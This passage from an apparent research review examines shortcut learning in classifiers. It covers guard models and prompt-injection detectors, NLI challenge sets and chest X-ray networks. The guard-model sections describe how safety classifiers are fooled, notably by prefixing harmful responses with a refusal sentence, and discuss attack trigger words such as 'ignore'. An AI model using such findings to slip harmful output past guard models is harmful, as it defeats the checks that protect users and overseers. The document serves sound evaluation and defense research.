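Qwen3Guard's gap is far too large to be a sampling accident, and it has three plausible explanations. The published test prompts may have been in the model's training data, a form of leakage called contamination. Young considers this possible but says the results cannot prove it. The model may also have learned a shortcut, such as relying on the typical wording of published attacks. Finally, the new prompts may have been harder. Young acknowledges that they may be biased towards attacks expected to succeed, and nearly all the models did worse on them, which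 fits this explanation.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) helps to separate the first two explanations because it checked what was in the classifiers' training data. It tested 15 related classifiers, which look for prompt injections in the information that tools return to AI agents. With false alarms limited to 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks in BIPIA but only 2.1% in AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks.

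PIGuard's public training data contained many BIPIA attacks, but none from the half that Liu used for the main test. Adding the overlapping half to the test would have raised its score only to 97.9%, so memorised attacks explain little of its success. But the training data also included full emails, tables and code from BIPIA, which looked much like the test items.

Liu also found that PIGuard's training data contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts. When Liu placed the attacks inside the output of simulated shopping tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those with the other nine. Training on the words of an attack showed no benefit when the surrounding text was unfamiliar, but nine attacks are too few to rule out a small one.

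This evidence suggests that PIGuard, at least, learned to depend on the form of the input rather than memorising. Evidence from another detector, made by Horizon-Labs, also supports this explanation. Liu checked the five main sources of the detector's training data that included agent or tool inputs and found no text from the benchmarks, but these inputs resembled the output of an agent's tools. The detector caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in the simulated shopping tools, but only 37.7% of those in BIPIA.

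The most relevant evidence on Qwen3Guard itself comes from *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026). They trained it further on seven datasets, then tested it on unseen examples from those datasets and on two datasets they had left out. On the left-out datasets, its F1 for unsafe examples fell from 91.3 to 36.9, but its accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 81.5%.

These numbers imply that at least 57% of the first test set was unsafe, compared with at most 24% of the second. F1 tends to be lower when unsafe examples are rarer, which explains part of the fall. But Llama Guard 3, which was trained on the same data and scored within a point of Qwen3Guard on the familiar datasets, did much better on the new ones, with an F1 of 66.1. One of the new datasets, ToxicChat, comes from real conversations with a chatbot, so its examples were not designed to be hard. The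 result makes it more likely that Qwen3Guard generalises poorly, but it doesn't show how much of Young's 57-point gap was due to harder prompts.

### Results from newer guard models

Some developers now routinely report results on datasets they did not train on. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained three versions of their guard model, each on a different dataset, and reported results separately for familiar and unfamiliar data. Readers can see the gap between the two for each training set instead of a single average.

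Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tried to make shortcuts less useful during training. Their model hides parts of a text and checks whether it can fill them in better by assuming the text is safe or unsafe. It has to account for the whole text, so a single suspicious phrase should have less influence. After training on two datasets, the model averaged an F1 of 84.9 on six unseen ones, almost the same as the 84.8 of WildGuard, which predicts the label directly. On a seventh dataset, of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, it classified 87.9% correctly, compared with WildGuard's 77.0%.

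These scores are much higher than those in *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), which tested three released guard models on a wider range of inputs. Granite Guardian 3.1, Qwen3Guard-8B and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B averaged 58%, 68% and 69% accuracy across 13 datasets. They raised few false alarms but missed 46% to 59% of the inputs they should have flagged. Five of the datasets consist of prompt injections, so the averages may be low partly because these models handle such inputs poorly in general.

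Faulkner and colleagues then used other models to predict when a guard model was wrong, and tested these predictions with LODO. The best method for Qwen3Guard gave GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples. Its predictions were correct 79% of the time on average, compared with 68% for assuming that the guard was always right. But it beat that assumption on only 6 of the 13 datasets, so an operator could not count on it to work for a new source of prompts.

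## Edited examples that set the shortcut against the concept

Leaving out a dataset can show that a classifier depends on familiar sources, but it doesn't identify what the classifier uses in place of the intended concept. Researchers who suspect a particular shortcut can test for it by writing or editing examples so that the shortcut and the concept lead to different answers, then checking which answer the predictions match. A collection of such examples is called a challenge set.

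An editor can keep the shortcut and change the concept. "How to kill a Python process" has the same verb as a question about murder, but it is a harmless question about computers, so a classifier that flags it is probably responding to the word. An editor can also change the shortcut without changing the concept, so the right answer stays the same. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping the left-right markers on two X-rays without changing the lungs.

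Challenge sets are efficient because almost every item is informative. The shortcut model in the earlier worked example scored 99% on held-in data, but it would score zero on a set containing only informative items.

### Sentence pairs that defeat word overlap

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, applied this idea to natural language inference. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI used three rules of thumb, or heuristics, instead of working out what the sentences mean. This table gives an example where each heuristic fails, and the number of MultiNLI training pairs that support or contradict it:

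| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: accept any hypothesis built from the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence: accept any unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
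| Constituent: accept any complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, so the counts overlap.

Lexical overlap gives the right answer for 89% of the MultiNLI pairs it covers. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care", and a model could learn a separate rule for those. The exceptions are also rare among the 392,702 training pairs, so a held-in test of 10,000 pairs with the same proportions would contain about seven of them, too few to affect the score noticeably.

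McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. Each heuristic gives the right answer for half of its pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so that a model couldn't answer by rejecting implausible sentences. They also chose verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the relevant constructions, so that unfamiliar grammar wouldn't explain a failure.

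"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, then the state of the art. The models scored between 67% and 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS they almost always answered "entailment", so they were nearly perfect where the heuristics give the right answer and mostly scored below 10% where they don't. Guessing would score 50%. BERT was wrong on every example that swapped the subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

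People also find HANS harder than MultiNLI. Online workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in another study. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. But the workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), while nearly all the models' errors came from wrongly answering "entailment". The heuristics predict that pattern, and general difficulty does not.

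BERT probably had the necessary knowledge of grammar, since it had done well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues suspected that training on MultiNLI did too little to make it use that knowledge. They added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data and retrained all four models. Three of them then did very well on HANS. The fourth, which has no information about word order, still failed on pairs that depend on it. BERT's score on the ordinary MultiNLI test set rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so a developer could not have told from that score which version used word order.

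The repair was less complete than the new HANS scores suggest. In another experiment, the researchers left some templates out of the added data and tested BERT on those. BERT did well on some of them, but it got every left-out passive pair wrong when the right answer was entailment, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer". The added data still contained many passive pairs with the opposite answer, so BERT had probably replaced the old shortcut with a new one, rejecting any hypothesis that followed a passive premise.

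### A hundred models with the same score

BERT's result on HANS could also have been partly luck. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI from the same pretrained network, varying only the random starting values of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples. On 9,815 evaluation pairs from MultiNLI, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

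Performance on HANS was fairly consistent in five of its six categories. In the sixth, where lexical overlap wrongly suggests entailment, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On pairs that swap the subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

This is a clear case of underspecification. A developer who chose the copy with the best held-in score would have learned almost nothing about how it handles word order. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models, which found that the copies that followed word overlap and the copies that used syntax lie in separate "basins", regions of low-loss parameter settings with higher loss between them. Training can end in either region, and the loss does little to move it to the other.

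A score on a challenge set therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested. If a developer retrains the model with the same code and data, the new copy needs its own test.

### Larger language models on HANS

BERT models trained on MultiNLI in the ordinary way still fail when lexical overlap misleads. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts automatically, reports that they averaged 84.6% on MultiNLI and 9.5% on the HANS pairs of this kind.

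Larger language models do much better, even without training on MultiNLI. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) gave GPT-4o both tests with an instruction but no worked examples. It scored 91% on MultiNLI and 82% on HANS, while the BERT models they trained scored 52% on HANS. GPT-4o is an old model, so current ones may have closed much of the remaining gap. HANS is still in use. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) uses 300 of its pairs to check whether users can tell from a model's stated probabilities when it makes this kind of mistake.

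A higher score on a challenge set can mislead. Min and colleagues also raised GPT-4o's HANS score to 87% by adding a formal representation of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, but its MultiNLI score fell to 75%. The representations exaggerated small differences in wording, so GPT-4o rejected entailment more often. This helps on HANS, where half the pairs contain sentences that look alike but the first does not entail the second. The researchers conclude that the improvement did not come from a better grasp of meaning. Reporting accuracy separately for each correct label makes such a change easier to spot.

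### Small edits to ordinary test items

HANS consists of artificial sentences and covers only three heuristics. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method that stays closer to ordinary data. People who know a dataset well edit its test items slightly, usually in ways that change the right answer. An edited item keeps most of the original wording, including any annotation artifacts. For example, in one dataset a model must decide whether an argument supports or opposes a claim. Changing the claim from "Should uniforms be worn at school" to "Should uniforms be banned at school" reverses the answer, while the argument stays almost the same.

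The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. These are the results for five of them:

| Task | Original items | Edited items | Right on every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a film review is favourable | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Decide whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Answer yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
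| Decide whether a sentence is true of two photographs | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Decide which of two events came first | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |

The last column gives contrast consistency, Gardner and colleagues' term for the share of groups in which the model gets the original and all its edited versions right. This is stricter than accuracy. If an edit reverses a yes/no answer, a model that ignores the edit still gets one of the two versions right, so its accuracy is 50% but its consistency is zero. Consistency also tends to fall as the number of edits per item rises, so the rows are not directly comparable.

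The largest contrast with a headline score came from a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, which had scored 95.7% on a standard test. The researchers tested it on phrases that can attach to either a verb or a noun. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" describes the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it describes the demanding. The parser got both versions right for only 17.3% of 150 such pairs. It seems to have chosen mostly by the words before the phrase and ignored the phrase's content.

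The researchers checked whether the edited items were simply harder by answering some themselves, with nobody answering a set they had written. Their accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on film reviews and 1.2 points on arguments, compared with 9.6 and 4.6 points for the models. But on a reading test called Quoref, their scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so greater difficulty may explain a good part of the model's drop.

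Contrast sets are fairly quick to make. For most of the datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits would take between 17 and 50 hours. Gardner and colleagues advise against choosing edits by watching how a model responds, because the set would then reflect that model's weaknesses. They also recommend publishing contrast sets with new datasets, before anyone has built models around the original test.

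### Harmless prompts in the form of attacks

Similar edits can help explain why the jailbreak probes in *False Sense of Security* did so badly on unfamiliar datasets. The paper compares the probes with a naive Bayes classifier, which learns only how often words and short phrases occur under each label. On held-in data, the classifier did nearly as well as the probes, scoring between 84% and 100% and usually above 95%. Like the hypothesis-only baselines for NLI, this result shows that a shortcut was available, but not that the probes used it.

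The researchers then edited the malicious prompts in two steps. First, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless and keep the grammar and length the same. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Then they had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions so that they no longer had the form of the originals. These are the accuracies of probes that had learned from one malicious dataset and the harmless instructions in a dataset called Alpaca:

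| Language model | Malicious dataset | Held-in test | Harmless, same form | Harmless, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

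Across all the datasets and models tested, the probes were 8% to 37% accurate on the harmless prompts that kept their original form. Every error on these prompts is a false alarm, so the probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of them. These results don't measure how many real attacks the probes would miss.

Accuracy recovered when the form changed and the content stayed harmless, which is good evidence that the probes relied on form. But the rewritten prompts were sometimes odd. GPT-4o was instructed to use harmless words that resembled the harmful ones, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Paraphrasing probably also made the wording more natural, which may explain some of the recovery. Making equally odd substitutions in ordinary harmless prompts would have helped to separate the effect of form from the effect of odd wording.

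Little in the training data required the probes to learn anything else. Each probe was trained on malicious prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another, the same arrangement that DeGrave and colleagues called worst-case confounding in COVID-19 X-rays. The retraining experiment with HANS suggests that adding harmless prompts that match the malicious ones in form could help, though *False Sense of Security* does not test this.

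Such a repair can work only if the activations contain information about harm as well as form. When asked directly whether prompts were harmful, the language models classified at least 96.5% of them correctly in each of four datasets. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because harm and form were also correlated in those datasets. In plots of the activations, the harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites overlapped. But the plots show only the directions in which the activations vary most, and a probe could use a different direction.

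The probe could also learn a new shortcut, as BERT seems to have done with passives. If one language model wrote all the matched harmless prompts, the probe could learn to recognise that model's style. GPT-4's NLI hypotheses were easy to classify for a similar reason. A fair test of the repair would use matched pairs from a different writer and check that the probe still catches real attacks.

### Harmless prompts with alarming words

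Single words can also trigger false alarms. The XSTest prompt set includes safe questions that contain alarming words, such as the one about the Python process. The probes in *False Sense of Security* flagged 40% to 80% of these safe questions.

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a similar test, NotInject, for prompt injection detectors. They compared how often each word appeared in attacks and in ordinary prompts, and kept 113 words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words, and the researchers checked the sentences by hand. One harmless question of this kind is whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code.

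This table shows how often several systems raised false alarms on these sentences and on other harmless text, and how many attacks they caught:

| System | False alarms on NotInject | False alarms on other harmless text | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
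| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard's result on NotInject is weaker evidence of a trigger-word shortcut than it appears, because the model flagged almost everything, including nearly three quarters of the other harmless text. ProtectAIv2 provides better evidence, because its false-alarm rate was three times as high when the sentences contained trigger words. Llama Guard 3 raised almost no false alarms, but it also caught few attacks, so NotInject is useful only alongside a measure of recall.

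Li and Liu developed their own detector, InjecGuard, using the kind of repair that *False Sense of Security* does not test. They first trained a version on ordinary data and fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the detector flagged was a likely trigger. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing these tokens, added the sentences to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of attacks caught rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. A more general method for reducing shortcuts cut false alarms about as much, but the detector then caught only 65.5% of attacks.

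This is encouraging, but NotInject was not an independent test of the repair. The same language model wrote both the added training sentences and the test sentences, with one to three suspicious words in each, so the detector could have learned to recognise that model's style. False alarms on other harmless text also fell, but only from 18.6% to 14.3%.

Several newer guard models raise very few false alarms on NotInject. This table uses results from Lek and colleagues, including those for LLaDA-Guard, their own model. PHTest contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. The last column is the average F1 on six other datasets:

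| Guard model | False alarms on NotInject | False alarms on PHTest | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.3% | 5.2% | 78.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 0.9% | 6.8% | 75.8 |
| LLaDA-Guard (8B) | 0.0% | 12.1% | 84.9 |
| NemoGuard (8B) | 0.6% | 19.7% | 83.2 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 1.5% | 23.0% | 84.8 |

These guards mainly detect harmful content, not prompt injections, so they were less likely to associate "ignore" with danger. PHTest is more relevant to them, and the differences on it are much larger. The two Llama Guard models raised the fewest false alarms of the five but had the lowest average F1. LLaDA-Guard's results suggest that a guard can avoid many of these false alarms without performing worse overall.

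### Safe answers to dangerous questions

Guard models also check a language model's responses. The intended concept is then whether the response is harmful, but a guard model can use the user's question as a shortcut because harmful responses usually follow harmful questions.

Lek and colleagues tested this with 250 safe responses. They paired each response first with a safe question and then with an unsafe one, and asked each guard to judge the response. Switching to the unsafe question raised the share of responses flagged by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. The share rose by less than one point for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which have separate instructions for judging questions and responses. The wording of the instructions may therefore matter as much as the training data.

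### Refusals at the start of harmful answers

A shortcut can also lead a guard to pass a harmful response. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines two widely used training sets for guard models. WildGuardMix has 10,651 refusals among its responses to harmful prompts, none of them labeled "harmful". GR-Train has 19,750 refusals, 114 of them labeled "harmful".

This pattern comes from how developers collect the data. They often get harmless responses from language models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful requests, and harmful responses from models without it. Even when every label is correct, a guard can learn to treat any response containing a refusal as harmless. That rule fails when a response begins by refusing and then gives the dangerous information anyway.

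Feng and colleagues took harmful responses and added a short refusal at the beginning, without changing the rest. They tried three refusals and, as a control, three sentences that did not refuse anything. This table gives results for five guards on 282 harmful responses. The last two columns show the share of all 282 that a guard had flagged before the edit but passed after at least one of the three additions:

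| Guard model | Flagged before the edit | Lost after a refusal | Lost after a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner (1B) | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 (8B) | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning (4B) | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

A single refusal sentence accounted for all of WildGuard's losses, reversing more than half of its correct verdicts. On a second test set, WildGuard originally flagged 84.8% of the harmful responses, and the refusals reversed its verdict on 54.8% of all harmful responses. The control sentences served the same purpose as the random patches in the experiment with X-ray markers. They make it very unlikely that WildGuard was merely reacting to added text.

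The effect seems to depend on the meaning of the refusal and not only on individual words. A fragment of one refusal that didn't refuse anything changed none of WildGuard's verdicts. As the researchers added words that made the refusal more complete, the share of lost verdicts rose from 4.6% to 21.4%. Refusals also worked in the middle or at the end of a response, and on the second test set they were slightly more effective at the end than at the beginning.

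Misclassifying the edited responses as real refusals explains at most part of the guards' errors. Five of the nine guards in the study also label whether a response is a refusal, so Feng and colleagues could check this. When an added sentence changed a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless, it also changed the refusal label in only 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the guard.

WildGuard and GuardReasoner were trained on the two datasets with the skewed labels. The two Nemotron guards were trained on data based on Aegis2, whose developers added 5,200 artificial safe responses. Some of these refuse, while others explain the possible harm, offer different help or steer the conversation elsewhere. For both Nemotron guards, refusals did little more damage than control sentences. This fits the idea that more varied data weakens the shortcut, but the guards also differ in other ways. Training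 copies of the same model on each kind of data would be a better test.

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers have not published the makeup of their training data, had the same weakness. With the refusal at the beginning, Llama Guard 3 stopped flagging 18.1% of harmful responses in its one-billion-parameter version and 6.4% in its eight-billion-parameter version. The figures for Qwen3Guard were 8.9% in its smallest version and 6.0% in its eight-billion-parameter version.

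The researchers then tried to remove the shortcut without retraining the guards. In each guard, they found and switched off a small set of internal components that produced the wrong verdicts when a refusal was present. They used 300 examples from WildGuardMix, all with the refusal at the beginning. Across seven guards, average losses on the first test set fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and WildGuard's fell from 37.7% to 2.9%. Switching off the components also reduced average losses when the refusal was in the middle or at the end, and the guards remained about as good at recognising real refusals.

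Average F1 on unedited responses barely changed after the repair, from 75.3 to 75.0. But most of the guards flagged more of the harmful responses, so they must also have made more false alarms for F1 to stay about the same. For the smaller Llama Guard 3, the published scores imply that precision fell from about 70% to 57%. The guards had become more likely to flag responses in general, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. For WildGuard the shift was smaller, with precision falling from about 87% to 81%, so it is unlikely to explain most of the drop in losses.

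This repair worked much better than Fomin's attempt to remove shortcut features from a probe, which barely changed the probe's score on mixed datasets. Feng and colleagues had identified one specific shortcut and could measure its effect directly, whereas Fomin was trying to close a gap that could have had many causes.

### Shortcuts that nobody has suspected

An edit tests only the shortcut its writer had in mind. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets can show that a model has failed to learn the concept but not that it has succeeded, because nobody can write every possible variation of an item.

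Software can widen the search for shortcuts. Li and Liu checked every token and found triggers without having to guess them, but their method can find only triggers that work alone. *UNMASK* also looks for combinations, such as the relative length of the premise and hypothesis, or a word in one together with a word in the other. When the researchers trained BERT to rely less on the shortcuts they had found, its accuracy on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap misleads rose from 9.5% to 54.3%. It rose to about 40% when they used simpler methods to find the shortcuts. But 54.3% is still close to guessing, and results varied widely between training runs.

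The size of an effect on edited examples also doesn't reliably predict how often a model will fail in use. Harmful responses that begin with a refusal may be rare in ordinary conversations, but attackers could make them common by telling a language model to begin its answers with a refusal.

A detector can pass a test for one shortcut and still depend on another. InjecGuard's developers made it less sensitive to trigger words, but NotInject does not test for its dependence on the format of the surrounding text. They later published it as PIGuard, the detector that caught most attacks in BIPIA but almost none in AgentDojo.

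## Subgroups hidden inside the average

The tests described so far all need something new, such as a retrained model, X-rays from another hospital or edited examples. Developers can also learn a lot from their existing test set by labelling it in more detail and reporting a score for each subgroup.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named the problem that this check exposes in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Hidden stratification means that a dataset contains groups of cases that nobody has labelled separately and that can affect how well a model does. A model may fail on one of these groups and still have a good overall score.

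### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Their best-known example is a published network for reading chest X-rays, trained on the NIH collection. A radiologist looked through its mistakes on collapsed lungs and noticed that many of the cases it had missed showed no chest drain. The network might therefore have learned to detect this treatment instead of the disease. The radiologist then labelled the test set for drains, which allowed separate scores:

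| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a drain | 0.94 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 |

Precision also differed, at 0.90 for patients with a drain and 0.60 for those without. The network was therefore weakest on untreated patients, who were in the most danger. A collapsed lung can kill if left untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of the collapsed lungs in their test set had drains, which doesn't quite fit their other numbers. If they compared both groups with the same negative X-rays, the overall AUC should be the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by size, or 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91. The reported AUC is 0.87, which would fit a share of about 60%. Later counts are lower too, at 63% for the official NIH test set and under half for another set of NIH images. The share is therefore uncertain,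 but the gap between the groups doesn't depend on it.

### How the average hides the failure

Suppose that a test set contains 1,000 collapsed lungs, and that two networks find these (invented) numbers of them:

| | X-rays | Found by network A | Found by network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 800 | 760 (95%) | 792 (99%) |
| Without a drain | 200 | 80 (40%) | 60 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 840 (84%) | 852 (85.2%) |

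Network B has better overall recall but finds fewer of the untreated patients, so a developer choosing by overall recall would pick the more dangerous network.

Accuracy hides the missed untreated patients even more. If the test set also has 9,000 X-rays without a collapsed lung, and network A wrongly flags 5% of them, its accuracy is 93.9%. If it missed all 200 untreated patients, its accuracy would still be 93.1%.

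### Replications, and a gap between men and women

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with networks trained on Stanford's CheXpert collection. Each test had 300 positive X-rays and the same number of negative ones without drains. Only the positives changed. These are the average AUCs after training on 24,000 images:

| Positive X-rays | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on NIH |
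|---|---|---|
| Half with drains | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| All with drains | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| None with drains | 0.77 | 0.66 |

A network that recognised only drains would score 1 on the second row and 0.5 on the third, so these networks had learned something else as well. Training on more images raised all the scores but didn't close the gap. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) also closely reproduced the original NIH result, using drain labels generated by another network.

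The choice of negatives affects the measured gap. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap in a classifier built on a medical vision-language model, with AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But they divided the negative X-rays by drain status too. Within each group, drains can't help distinguish positives from negatives, so a network that relied on them entirely would show no gap. Their drain labels for the negatives also came from software, and three of the five images they checked by eye had been wrongly labelled as drain-free.

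Doctors may be more likely to drain large collapses, which are easier to see, and this could also explain the original gap. But in *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found that their networks gave higher scores to X-rays with drains even when the lung had not collapsed, which suggests that the size of the collapse is not the whole explanation.

They were investigating why such networks perform differently on men and women, a gap that earlier researchers had found but not explained. In their CheXpert sample, about half of the men and about half of the women with a collapsed lung had drains. Among patients without a collapsed lung, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had drains. The formula used earlier for a hospital or a portable scanner gives a program that recognises only drains an AUC of 0.68 for women and 0.64 for men.

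The gap between the sexes in the real networks was significant on the ordinary test set (p < 0.001), but not when Olesen and colleagues balanced the set so that the same proportion of men and women had drains (p > 0.1). They conclude that drains cause a large part of the gap. They compared only ten training runs, so they could have missed a small remaining difference. A developer who had reported results only by sex would have found the gap and probably looked for its cause in anatomy.

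### Gaps without a shortcut

A low score in a subgroup doesn't always mean that the model uses a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones, which are harder to see. A network tested on X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands did worst on degenerative joint disease (AUC 0.76, against 0.91 overall), but a radiologist's review suggested that only 60% of those cases had been labelled abnormal. Some of the network's apparent errors may therefore have been errors in the labels. The evidence for a shortcut in the drain case comes from knowing what a drain is and from testing its effect on the scores.

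### Searching for subgroups automatically

The radiologist found the drains by looking at mistakes, which takes time and may miss rare patterns. Slice-discovery methods (a "slice" is a subgroup) automate part of the search and need no subgroup labels. Most first convert each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. They then group images with similar embeddings into clusters and rank the clusters by how badly the model does on them. Finally, a person looks at the worst clusters and tries to work out what their images have in common.

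Oakden-Rayner and colleagues rediscovered the problem with chest drains using a simple clustering method. Among X-rays of collapsed lungs, 17% of those in a high-error cluster showed drains, compared with 84% in a low-error cluster. The method barely separated the known subgroups in X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands. *Slicing Through Bias* identified heart-monitor cables as a new possible source of error in networks that detect atelectasis (airless lung tissue). In samples of 100 images without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of those from the worst cluster and 10% of those from the best.

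Methods for finding the subgroups on which a model fails miss many of them. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) built 1,235 test problems from photographs, X-rays and brain recordings, each with a subgroup on which a model was known to fail. Its method found the subgroup in 36% of the problems, and earlier methods found it in at most 23%.

People can also misread what the software finds. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed clusters of everyday photographs to 15 computer science students, who described the kind of image they thought a model failed on. The researchers then tested the model on new images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points below average. Of the descriptions based on Domino's clusters, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for a second method and 35%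 for randomly chosen errors.

Three students described each cluster of images, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the clusters from the two methods. Descriptions that fitted more of the images in a cluster were no more likely to be correct. The software searches for errors, so it can group the few pictures of broccoli on pizza that a model got wrong and leave out the many it got right.

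*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang et al., 2026) applied a version of Domino to a network that detects enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 clusters Domino found, a wider range than across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam.

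Part of that range follows from the method, which uses the network's own predictions to form the clusters. In the worst cluster, the network flagged nearly everyone, so its recall and false-positive rate were both 98%. Other clusters are more informative. One consisted largely of men with a high body-mass index, and the network found only about 10% of their enlarged hearts. Another contained many patients with pacemakers. The researchers could not explain some clusters, including two with similar recorded characteristics whose recall differed by 24 percentage points.

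The embedding can also hide a failure. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) argues that networks learn to ignore differences in image quality, so embeddings may not record them. The paper instead groups X-rays by their mix of fine and coarse detail. For fluid around the lungs in the NIH collection, the AUC was 0.645 on a group of images with an unusual mix, compared with at least 0.82 on every group defined by age, sex or view. In a Spanish collection, however, performance was above average on the unusual images for two of the three conditions tested.

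### Models that never report a collapsed lung

Sometimes the useful labels already exist and the developers have only averaged over them. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five open models on 6,048 yes/no questions about NIH X-rays. Each question asked whether the image showed one of seven findings. For every finding there were 432 positive and 432 negative images, balanced by age and sex. One model answered "no" to nearly everything. This table gives the other four models' overall accuracy and their recall for four of the findings:

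| | MedGemma-4B | Lingshu-7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 69.8% | 62.0% | 53.4% | 51.8% |
| Recall: atelectasis | 94.7% | 63.2% | 48.4% | 1.9% |
| Recall: infiltration (a hazy shadow) | 60.4% | 58.6% | 64.1% | 40.0% |
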